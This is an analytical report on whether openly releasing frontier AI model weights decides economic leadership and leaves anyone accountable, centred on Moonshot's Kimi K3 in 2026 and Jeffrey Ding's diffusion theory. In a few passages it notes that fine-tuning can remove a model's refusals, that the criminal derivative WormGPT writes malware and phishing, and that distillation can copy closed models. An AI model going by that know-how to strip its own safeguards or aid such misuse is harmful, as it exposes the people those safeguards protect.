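# Open release of frontier AI: whether it decides who leads, and who answers for it

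## What open release is and what the dispute is about

Open release of an AI model means publishing the trained model so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The essential part is the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and a model released this way is called an open-weight model. A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and everyone else uses it through an app or a paid connection. According to the OECD article *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, more than half of the general-purpose models on the market in 2025 were open-weight. At the frontier, meaning among the most capable models at a given time, the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell closed models, while Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of theirs.

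People disagree about whether developers should openly release frontier models. Supporters argue that open release spreads AI throughout an economy, a process economists call diffusion, and that diffusion decides which firms and countries lead. Critics argue that once anyone can obtain and modify a copy of a model, nobody answers for the harm it does. The dispute reached a critical point in the United States in July 2026, over a Chinese model named Kimi K3.

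### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

A language model is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds text into the calculation and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the calculation is good at predicting what comes next. Training has two stages. Pretraining builds the model's basic capabilities and takes a great deal of computing power, and post-training then refines how the model handles particular tasks, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

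Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, is simpler. A computer loads the weights, turns the user's words into numbers and calculates the next fragment of text, then repeats the calculation with that fragment added. Anyone with the weights, the program that applies them and a big enough machine can do this without involving the developer. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's public description of its model of that name, reports 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are used to produce any one fragment. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), small enough to fit on an ordinary external drive. The machine to run it costs far more than the drive. Moonshot's page names a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips.

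Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the weights and needs only a small share of the original computing power, so a healthcare company can take a general model and train it on its own medical data. The result is a derivative, a model made by altering or combining released weights. Derivatives include ordinary products and criminal tools. NPR (2026) reported that Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged basing its latest product on a Moonshot model. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes WormGPT, a derivative of the open model GPT-J that criminals use to write malware and phishing emails. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, because that tendency comes largely from training and is stored in the same weights as everything else.

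Distillation doesn't require access to a model's weights. A developer sends a stronger model, the teacher, many questions and trains another model, the student, on the answers. The student learns to imitate the teacher without going through the same training, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explained. Companies routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Outsiders can also distill any closed model whose owner sells access, so keeping weights secret only partly protects against copying.

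### From closed service to open source

An AI system has several parts, and its developer can publish some and withhold others. Nobel and colleagues, two law professors and an engineer, count eight: computing hardware and the energy it uses; training data; source code; weights; the system prompt, a standing instruction the developer adds to each user's request; operational controls and records, such as content filters and usage logs; the application through which people use the model; and the people whose expertise builds it. Each part can be open to a different degree. Anthropic, for instance, keeps the weights of its Claude models private but publishes their system prompts.

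Nobel and colleagues also surveyed ten leading models part by part, and their results allow a rough ordering. The last row gives a definition from the non-profit Open Source Initiative because none of the ten models meets it.

| Position | Example | Weights | Code to run it | Code to train it | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Private | Private | Private | Private |
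| Open weights, restricted licence | Llama 4 (Meta) | Public, with limits on use | Public | Private | Private |
| Open weights, permissive licence | R1 (DeepSeek) | Public | Public | Private | Private |
| Most parts open | Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | Public | Public | Public | Partly public |
| Open source | Open Source Initiative's definition | Public | Public | Public | Public |

The second and third rows differ in their licences. Meta's licence for the earlier Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate separate terms, and an attached policy lists forbidden uses. Permissive licences require little beyond credit. Moonshot's licence for K3 falls somewhere between. A business that sells access to hosted models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, must sign an agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Willison observed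 that Moonshot consistently calls K3 "open weight" rather than "open source", a distinction that press reports often drop.

James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), thinks the distinction is the central issue. In HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), he called the release of weights alone "open distribution", because users can run the model but can't see what went into it or why it behaves as it does. Outside investigators looking into a failure can likewise test the model's behaviour but can't check the training that produced it.

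### What changes once the weights are out

The developer of a closed model can switch it off. In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. No order could take published weights offline, because every download is a complete working copy that remains after the original is deleted. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how several governments treat open-weight models, says that nobody can recall these models and that fine-tuning can bypass their built-in safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that prevention alone will not be enough once weights are public, and it calls for tools to trace harmful models already in circulation.

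The developer also loses sight of how people use the model. Requests to a closed model pass through machines where the developer can block or record them, while a downloaded model can run entirely on the user's own computer or in the user's data centre. Corrections don't automatically reach downloaded copies either. Chinmayi Sharma, who co-wrote the eight-part taxonomy, pointed out in GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) that a user can keep running an old version after the developer has discovered a serious vulnerability in it.

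Other companies can also host the model, if the licence allows it and they have the hardware. On the day K3's weights appeared, seven providers were selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Smaller models can run on a laptop without a host, but K3 is too big for nearly everyone's own equipment, so many of its users will go through one. A host can keep logs and cut off customers, much as a closed developer can.

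### July 2026

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, at first only as a paid service, and promised to release the weights by 27 July, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks, a little behind the best closed models, at a much lower price than comparable models.

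Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration were again looking for ways to restrict Chinese open models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American access without a licence. The White House had considered an order letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials opposed to regulation stopped these efforts, but some of those officials had since left.

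In the same week, officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions. Moonshot denied the charge, and several AI researchers doubted it was technically plausible. On 22 July, 179 startups wrote to the administration that blocking foreign models would amount to "a tax on intelligence" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Trump under pressure from all sides*).

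The industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed two days later. More than 20 companies signed at first, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. The letter does not mention China or K3. Its central claim is that American leadership will be measured by "a strong, open ecosystem that diffuses into every sector" rather than by any single frontier model. The signatories argue that open weights help because startups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They expect competition to spread to cloud services, chips and applications, and say customers who control their own models and data avoid dependence on one supplier. They ask policymakers to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and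 tools, and avoid premature restrictions. They also want targeted legal and commercial rules against unlawful extraction through distillation, but no sweeping limits on the technique.

The letter's signatories also concede that a developer that publishes weights gives up control of them, and that altered copies are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that a broad community of researchers will find and repair flaws. They add that closed models can also be breached and misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. These arguments bear on how much harm occurs, but they do not settle who should answer for harm done with a modified version, and the signatories propose no way to determine this.

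Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July, the day Moonshot released the weights. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He agreed with the letter on access, customer control and its remedy for distillation, and on competition "at least for some use cases". He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence takes years.

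Amodei most fears an authoritarian government having more powerful AI than the United States, and he thinks publishing weights makes no difference to that danger. His second fear is misuse and misaligned behaviour. He thinks open weights may be riskier in this respect, since guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply and nobody can withdraw a release, but he sees no use in banning them for US businesses, which are unlikely to be the culprits. He would keep powerful chips from China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The two documents overlap a good deal, but they differ partly over what leading means. The signatories judge it by use across the economy, while Amodei judges it by who has the most powerful model.

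Each side stood to gain from its position. Microsoft sells cloud computing and Nvidia sells chips, and open models raise demand for both, as GZERO Media pointed out. Moonshot, a challenger, gets an ecosystem of outside developers without having to build it. Anthropic earns its money from closed models, had reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and was preparing to go public. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this had ever been his goal. Google and OpenAI don't fit this pattern well, because both depend on closed models but signed the letter over the weekend after it appeared. Anthropic was then the only frontier lab that had not signed.

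The United States has not banned Chinese open-weight models. In August the White House adopted a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, which leaves open models unrestricted afterwards, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no Entity List action by mid-October. The US government has since turned to computing power, and a rule in force since 19 November covers overseas data centres that supply large amounts of it to Chinese companies. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), China has meanwhile drafted export controls that could apply to models with two trillion parameters or more. K3 has more than two trillion parameters, so the controls could apply to it.

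### The two arguments

The leadership argument, in its full form, is stronger than the letter. The signatories call open weights "an important part" of the foundation for diffusion, which leaves room for other routes. The argument needs openness to be indispensable:

1. AI spreads widely and productively through an economy only if developers release capable models openly.
2. That spread, more than possession of the best single model, decides which firms and countries lead.
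3. Therefore open release decides who leads.

Firms in rival countries can download the same weights, so the argument is incomplete without a reason why the country or company that releases a model gains more from it than others do.

The accountability argument combines points that Amodei, Sharma and the Singapore document make separately, though Amodei, at least, does not draw its conclusion. An actor is accountable if it must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The letter's signatories already accept the first premise below and a weaker version of the second, with "difficult" in place of "cannot". The fourth premise matters more than it may seem to, because if closed developers escape consequences just as easily, openness is not at fault.

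1. Release ends the developer's control over the model and over what others make from it.
2. Investigators cannot trace a harm to the model, the modifier and the user that produced it.
3. Where they do trace it, no one can penalise those responsible.
4. Closed release does better on control, tracing and penalties.
5. Therefore open release leaves no one answerable.

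## What it means to diffuse AI and to lead in it

Testing the leadership argument requires a clear idea of what counts as spread and what counts as leading.

AI spreads in three stages. Access means people can get a model, adoption means they use it, and productive use means it changes what they produce or what production costs. A country can be far along in one stage and have barely started the next. After DeepSeek published a strong open model in early 2025, news media reported that Chinese hospitals, state firms and local governments were rapidly taking it up. Some months later, according to Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian-language summary of an article in that American journal, analysts found that institutions had mostly bought stand-alone machines with the model installed and had not connected it to their own software. They also found that small hospitals lacked the systems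 to collect the data the model needed, and that many, especially in the countryside, still kept patient records on paper. Such a hospital has access to a capable model, and has adopted it if a doctor occasionally consults it, but its treatment of patients hardly changes.

Leading also has several meanings. A country or firm has the frontier lead if it has the most capable models, and the adoption lead if it uses AI most widely and productively at home. It has the supplier lead if others depend on its models, chips or services. One country could hold all three leads, but at present none does. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found that Chinese open models appeared to be pulling ahead of American ones in how widely people download and build on them. Users chose DeepSeek's models because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough, even though other models performed better. *Two Loops*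 (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reported that developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest such family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Both findings concern the supply of models, not how much Chinese firms use AI or what they gain from it.

### Two imagined countries

Suppose a country called Arden has the best model in the world, while its neighbour Belmar has never built a model. Arden's laboratories and a few large companies use the model, and most other people there ignore it. In Belmar, hospitals, farms, factories and tax offices use somewhat weaker foreign models every day.

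Each economy's gain from AI is roughly the share of its work that AI reaches multiplied by the improvement in that work. With invented numbers, if Arden's model raises productivity by 40% in 5% of its economy, Arden gains about 2%. If Belmar's weaker models raise productivity by 20% in half of its economy, Belmar gains about 10%. If Belmar paid a third of that gain to foreign suppliers, it would still keep nearly 7%.

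Arden therefore has the frontier lead and Belmar has the adoption lead. Who has the supplier lead depends on where Belmar gets its models. If its firms rent them from Arden, Arden can raise the price or stop the service, much as US export controls took two Anthropic models offline in the summer of 2026. If Belmar's firms have downloaded weights from a third country, nobody can take those copies away, though Belmar still needs chips and may want the next version.

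Belmar is ahead on income and growth. But suppose the two countries go to war, and Arden's model can break into computer networks that Belmar's models can't defend. Arden may then win even if few of its citizens use AI. People who disagree about what leadership means largely disagree about which of these situations is more realistic.

The distinctions apply to firms too, but "leading" in AI is a different aim for different firms. A software company can lead at the frontier and earn its income by supplying AI to others, while a retailer that reorganises its business around a rented model may gain just as much without supplying AI to anyone.

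### Ding's theory of diffusion

The fullest case for judging countries by how widely they use a technology is *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Ding argues against the older leading-sector theory. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner summarised this theory as the claim that great powers became dominant through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors. A leading sector is a new and fast-growing industry, such as cotton textiles in the eighteenth century or chemicals in the nineteenth. If the theory is right, a government should fund its best laboratories and stop their discoveries from leaking abroad.

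In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Jeffrey Ding gives three marks of a general-purpose technology: it keeps improving over a long period, it has uses in a great many industries, and its full benefit depends on further inventions in those industries. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. Electric cars don't qualify, however important they are. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he pointed out that advances in AI are changing the electric car industry, but advances in electric cars are not changing AI.

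A general-purpose technology spreads slowly because it needs further inventions. In The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding described what happened when factories got electricity. A steam-powered factory had one central engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. At first, owners only replaced this engine with an electric one, and they gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own electric power and rearranged the factory around this. Every industry has to work out its own version of such a change, so a general-purpose technology takes decades to raise productivity across an economy, and Ding expects the same of AI.

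Ding then connects this slow spread to national power. A technology as broad as electricity or AI is too big for one country to monopolise, so several advanced countries will have firms near the frontier at any time. They differ much more in how many of their industries learn to use it. The country where more industries do so has faster productivity growth for decades, and one extra percentage point of growth a year makes an economy about a third larger after thirty years. In *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* (Kuo, 2025), Ding said that leadership depends less on having the most brilliant Silicon Valley than on good channels between Silicon Valley and places like Iowa City, where he grew up.

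Ding argues that some countries spread a technology better than others because of their education and training, which he calls skill infrastructure. Each industry needs people who understand the new technology well enough to adapt it. The engineering profession helps by turning scattered experience into standard methods that less expert people can follow, and engineers carry information between those who make the technology and those who use it. In his words, "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most". For AI, he recommends more support for community colleges and closer links between universities and companies.

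### Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan

Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) examine these cases and dispute some of them in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews with a reply from Ding.

France also produced many of the major breakthroughs of the first industrial revolution, so invention alone doesn't explain why Britain pulled ahead. Ding attributes Britain's success to its large number of people who understood applied mechanics. Mechanics' institutes held evening lectures, trade associations connected engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs, and mechanisation spread from one trade to the next.

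Germany and the United States both challenged Britain between 1870 and 1914. Germany had the better science and led in chemicals, and American chemistry students went there for their doctorates. The United States still came out on top, though the leading-sector theory would have predicted Germany. Ding credits the wide base of mechanical engineers that American schools trained, and the machine tools and interchangeable parts that American manufacturers adopted in almost every branch of industry.

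Japan failed to overtake the United States in the 1980s and 1990s, although many prominent commentators expected it to. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and were strong in semiconductors. Japanese productivity grew as fast as American productivity in the industries that made information technology, but fell far behind in the industries that used it intensively. Ding thinks Japan had too few software engineers, partly because its education ministry tried to control the curriculum centrally and partly because restrictive immigration policies kept foreign talent out.

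Japan is the most useful of the three cases for separating the theories. Both can explain a rich industrial country's success, but the leading-sector theory predicted a change of leader that did not happen. David Kang, a scholar of East Asia at the University of Southern California, offers the simpler explanation that Japan was too small. By his figures, Japan had about a third of America's population, so it would have needed three times America's income per person to match the American economy. Kang also blames Japan's unwillingness to reform, and notes that its economy grew by less than 1% a year between 1990 and 2019.

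Ding replied that he ranks powers by economic size combined with efficiency, and that on this measure Japan was a serious rival. Its income per person peaked at around 85% of the American level in the early 1990s, and its total output reached 71%. The two figures must rest on different ways of comparing currencies, because Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, and half the people at 85% of the income would produce only about 43% of the output. So Kang is probably right that Japan could not have overtaken the United States in size. But Kang's point doesn't explain why the industries that used computers lagged while those that made them kept up, which is Ding's best evidence.

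Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, object more generally that Ding tends to infer from the outcome which schools and institutions spread technology well, and they would like him to specify these in advance. If the right institutions are those the winner had, no case could count against the theory. Ding concedes that he gives no precise recipe. The institutions changed from evening lectures to computer science degrees, and only their function of widening the base of engineering skill stayed the same. He suggests that decentralised systems may be best at this because they respond faster to demand for new skills, but he leaves that for others to test. The book also includes a statistical study of software skills and computerisation across a wider range of countries, so the argument doesn't rest on the historical cases alone.

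Drezner questions how useful Ding's argument is. He asks how anyone can recognise a general-purpose technology before it has transformed the economy, and doubts that politicians will plan for benefits decades away. Ding answers that researchers can look for early signs in patents, for instance by counting how many fields use a technology's vocabulary. He replied to the second objection that his job was to find the answer, and that acting on it is up to the politicians.

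### China's diffusion deficit

Ding's best-known application of the theory is to present-day China. In his testimony to a US Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) argued that China was much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them. He calls this a diffusion deficit and compares China with the Soviet Union, whose scientific strength outsiders overestimated because they overlooked how poorly its economy absorbed new technology.

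To measure the deficit, Ding used the 2020 Global Innovation Index, the World Intellectual Property Organization's ranking of countries. He sorted its indicators into two groups. One reflects the capacity to invent and includes the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three companies. The other reflects the capacity to spread inventions and includes links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's world ranks within each group, so a lower number is better. The table adds two other comparisons from his testimony.

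| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank on invention (2020) | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average rank on diffusion (2020) | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Rank on access to and use of information technology (2017) | 83 | 16 |
| Universities with a researcher who published at a leading AI conference (2020–21) | 29 | 159 |

The United States and China ranked almost level on invention but about twenty places apart on diffusion. American companies also used cloud computing at more than twice the Chinese rate in 2018, which matters for AI because many firms access AI models through the cloud.

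These measures are indirect. Ding chose which indicators belonged in which group, and a plain average gives each of them equal weight. The United States also ranked fifteen places worse on diffusion than on invention, so China isn't the only country with such a gap, though its gap was more than twice as wide. The university count is meant to show how many places can train ordinary AI engineers, but it is based on research published at a leading conference, and a college could teach applied AI very well without publishing there. Most importantly, the data come from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and largely concern older technologies.

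Ding told the senators that Chinese language models trailed by years and that America's lead in AI capabilities should endure, but by July 2026 Kimi K3 was only a little behind the best closed models. That error concerned invention, which Ding's theory gives less weight than diffusion. He has kept to his view of diffusion. In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025), an interview held after DeepSeek's success, he again pointed to the many Chinese companies that don't use cloud services. In early 2026 he told the South China Morning Post, in an interview excerpted in *China vs. USA* (2026), that a "diffusion marathon" over decades would decide the contest.

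Newer evidence is mixed. The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S.-China AI gap has closed* (2026) cites a Chinese government-controlled body's report that more than 600 million people in China used generative AI by December 2025, up 142% in a year. Adoption was very fast, but these were individuals using chatbots and similar services, and Ding had already acknowledged that China was good at spreading consumer technology such as mobile payments. The newspaper also reports that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in weekly use on the OpenRouter marketplace. This is evidence that China leads in supplying models, not in adopting them, because the ranking tracks where models come from rather than where their users live.

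The article that Minval Politika summarised, however, suggests that the United States is ahead in business use. It puts the American market for business software at about ten times the size of China's and repeats the finding that American firms use the cloud at more than double the Chinese rate. So China may well have more people using AI, while American companies still look better prepared to profit from it. None of these figures directly measures how much AI has raised output in either country.

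### What the theory leaves open

Open release plays no part in Ding's explanation. A country with good engineers could spread AI through paid services, and free models might not be enough for a country with few engineers. The openness Ding values is openness to trade, foreign ideas and foreign talent. In his testimony he cites an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad. His work therefore partly supports the second premise of the leadership argument, that spread decides who leads, but not the first, that spread requires openly released models. The support is partial because Ding studies the rise and fall of countries, and the second premise also covers firms.

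Ding also limits his theory to long-run economic growth. He told the Senate that a focus on invention may be right where the issue is prestige, control of global supply chains or military power. Control of supply chains is close to what the supplier lead means here, so his theory doesn't settle how much that lead is worth either.

Ding's critics press him hardest on military power. He told The New Bazaar that many people in US national security think AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because they expect AI systems to help build better ones, suddenly accelerating progress. The leading country would then have the equivalent of a hundred million programmers, able to carry out cyberattacks and secure a decisive military advantage. Amodei similarly argued in January 2025 that a temporary lead might become durable because AI can help make smarter AI. The fear he put first in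 July 2026, of a more powerful authoritarian rival, fits that reasoning. On this view, the frontier lead matters most, because a country that loses it may never get the chance to benefit from decades of gradual adoption.

Ding doesn't claim to have refuted this. He said he reasons from how past technologies spread while these critics reason from what they see inside the leading laboratories, and that policy should draw on both. He still expects commercial use to be messier and slower than they do, since people will have to deploy and monitor the systems and reorganise their work around them. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the theory to war. They studied electricity and concluded that general-purpose technologies change military power broadly and after a delay, and favour armed forces that can draw on a strong industrial base.

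Ding's theory looks strongest for uses of AI that require millions of people to change how they work. It looks weakest where one organisation can use a capability without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it. Electricity may be a poor guide to those uses. To benefit from electricity, an army needed new equipment and training throughout its ranks, whereas a small unit with enough computing power could carry out a cyberattack using the best available model. The length of the lead also matters, because a lead that lasts only months is of little use unless the leader can do something irreversible in that time.

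The same consideration affects Ding's account of skills. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and so might come to drive its own spread. If models can adapt themselves to a hospital or factory, a country needs fewer ordinary engineers to put them to use. Ding has allowed that the useful skills may be creativity or clear communication instead of engineering. That would keep education important, but it would weaken the historical parallel behind his preference for engineers.

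### How Washington and Beijing define winning

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, describes a race for global dominance in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. This is mainly a supplier lead, so the plan promotes the export of American chips, models and software as a package to allies. The adoption lead is also part of the plan, which treats slow adoption by large organisations as a bottleneck. The frontier lead comes up in the wider debate. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) notes that people in Washington sometimes speak of a "race to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most mental tasks. Export controls on advanced chips serve the aim of a frontier lead, but Ding told China Leadership Monitor that they are an attempt to monopolise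 innovation at the expense of adoption at home.

China's "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council issued in August 2025, puts adoption first. It aims for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. According to RAND, Beijing wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries, at least ten times as much. Chinese leaders also want AI to strengthen the armed forces, and Ding notes that an earlier national plan set the goal of China becoming the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.

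The usefulness of targets like these depends on how officials count adoption. Victor Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard, made this point about Ding's whole approach when he asked what counts as successful uptake, and by whose measure. A hospital that installs a model but seldom uses it can raise the penetration rate without treating its patients any better.

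## Whether diffusion needs openness

The first premise of the leadership argument is that openness is necessary for diffusion, so without open models only a few people would use AI. Two other claims are easy to confuse with this one. One is that openness is sufficient for diffusion, so AI will be widely used once anyone can download a good model. The other is that openness only speeds diffusion up, by making AI cheaper or by bringing it to people whom closed services don't reach.

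A country that took up AI widely through closed services would show that diffusion doesn't need openness, and one that used little AI despite free access to good open models would show that openness isn't enough. The claim that openness speeds diffusion is harder to test, because nobody can observe a world in which developers never released weights, and most of the evidence for it concerns cost.

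### How open weights make AI cheaper

AI companies charge other businesses by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Only the developer of a closed model and its licensed partners can sell access to it, while many companies can compete to host an open model. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that in 2025 only OpenAI and Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's GPT-5, while 16 companies sold access to DeepSeek-V3. Five outlets sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

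Independent hosts of an open model don't have to recover the cost of training it. If one charges much more than it spends on computing, customers can buy the same model elsewhere, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. In the summer of 2025, the average price per million tokens, weighted by use, was $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. At those prices, a firm that processes 500 million tokens a month would pay $930 a month for closed models or $115 for open ones.

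Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, counted 27 hosts on the OpenRouter marketplace in November 2024 and 90 by December 2025. They found open models about 90% cheaper than closed models with similar benchmark scores. But competition among hosts was uneven in late 2025, when 137 open models had a single host and only 14 had ten or more. Hosts also often charged quite different prices for identical weights. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that more expensive hosts were consistently faster, but that price did not predict answer quality. Quality varies partly because hosts compress the weights differently, so buyers who want the saving need to test the hosts' answers.

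Closed models also became cheaper. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), price cuts accelerated from May 2024 because of a price war around DeepSeek and the launch of GPT-4o mini, a cheap closed model. By early 2026, Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 per million tokens. Open models probably forced some of these cuts, but closed developers also undercut one another, and prices alone don't show how much each contributed.

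Some advantages of open models don't appear in the price per token. A bank can run an open model on its own machines, which keeps customer records in-house. It can keep one version for as long as it likes, whereas the developer of a closed model can retire a version that the bank's software depends on. It can also fine-tune the model for its own trade or language. Singapore's national AI programme is building its flagship model on Alibaba's Qwen, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) represents openness as lowering the cost of making a model good enough for a particular application. Closed models can also be adapted, but only in the ways the developer offers.

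### What downloads and tokens measure

The most quoted evidence that open models are spreading comes from downloads on Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models there and counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, compared with 723 million of American ones and 163 million of European ones. Chinese models had overtaken American ones in summer 2025, and they were the basis of 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which covers downloads from 2020 to August 2025, found a similar shift away from Google, Meta and OpenAI, partly towards Chinese companies and partly towards independent developers and community groups.

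Lambert and Brand sort models by where the developer has its headquarters, so when a factory in Ohio downloads Qwen, the download counts toward the Chinese total.

Download counts also don't measure how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so software that fetches a small model each time it runs an automatic test can generate thousands of downloads, while a company can download a model once and serve a million customers from that copy. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which are quick to fetch, account for about three-quarters of the downloads. Kimi K3 is far larger. *Chinese AI models sweep top five spots in global usage ranking*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, put K3's downloads at 968,000 in August 2026, but K3 needs a data-centre server, so the number of organisations running it must have been far smaller.

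Totals also depend on which models are counted. The same article repeats a figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models from the state news agency Xinhua, almost nine times what Lambert and Brand counted in March. Lambert and Brand leave out image generators and other specialised models. They argue that downloads correlate strongly with the other available measures of use, which is a good reason to trust their ranking of suppliers.

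Token counts reflect use more closely, because a model processes tokens only when someone sends it a request. Chinese open models grew from 1.2% of tokens on OpenRouter in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30% in 2025, according to Gizmochina, a technology news site. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reported in July 2026 that Chinese models averaged 11% over 2025 and had exceeded 30% every week since early February 2026. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) put the six most used Chinese models at 111 trillion of the marketplace's 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, in the week to 22 November 2026.

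The share of open models from all countries has been less steady. Demirer and colleagues put it at about 25% in January 2025, 45% in August and 25% again in December. Nagle and Yue, who studied the same marketplace, found 15% to 30% between May and September, so the August peak is doubtful. In 2026 the investor Tunguz reported 69% in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*.

OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market, about 1% or less by Nagle and Yue's estimate. It processed a little over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, about as many as Microsoft's Azure AI service handled in a single quarter of that year. Its customers are mostly software developers, many at young companies, who chose a marketplace that makes it easy to switch models. About half of their usage is programming. OpenRouter's figures leave out chatbots, model developers' direct sales and models that firms run themselves.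 The South China Morning Post ignored these limits in its headline, *China’s open-source models make up 30% of global AI usage* (2025).

The evidence is thinner for established companies. Demirer and colleagues also had data on firms that bought AI through Azure up to June 2025. These firms could choose open models from Meta and DeepSeek, but only OpenAI's closed models were in wide use. Azure was OpenAI's main outlet among the big cloud companies, so it probably attracted firms that already wanted OpenAI's models. Still, making open models available didn't lead many firms to switch.

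### Why customers paid more for closed models

Nagle and Yue examined whether people used open models as much as the models' price and performance would predict. They collected daily figures for the models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025, took the lowest price any host charged for each, and matched each model to its benchmark scores. Open models cost 84% less than closed ones on average, and scored about 90% as high on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Yet they processed only 21% of the tokens and earned 4% of the revenue.

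Some customers were paying more for a model that scored lower on benchmarks. Alibaba's open Qwen3 235B scored 75% on GPQA, against 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and also did better on a coding benchmark. It cost $0.18 per million tokens, while GPT-4.1 cost $2.00. Customers still used GPT-4.1 many times as much.

To see whether this was a general pattern, Nagle and Yue fitted an equation to the July figures:

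log(tokens) = a × log(price) + b × benchmark scores + c × openness

The coefficient c measures how much more or less people use an open model than a closed one with the same price and scores. Across seven versions of the equation, some of which omit price or scores, c ranged from about −1.0 to −2.1. Because the equation uses logarithms, these values mean that open models had between 37% and 12% of the use of comparable closed models. The gap was not statistically significant in the versions that let the effect of openness vary with the benchmark scores. Nagle and Yue stress that the result is a correlation, since a model's reputation or reliability, which the equation omits, could affect its use.

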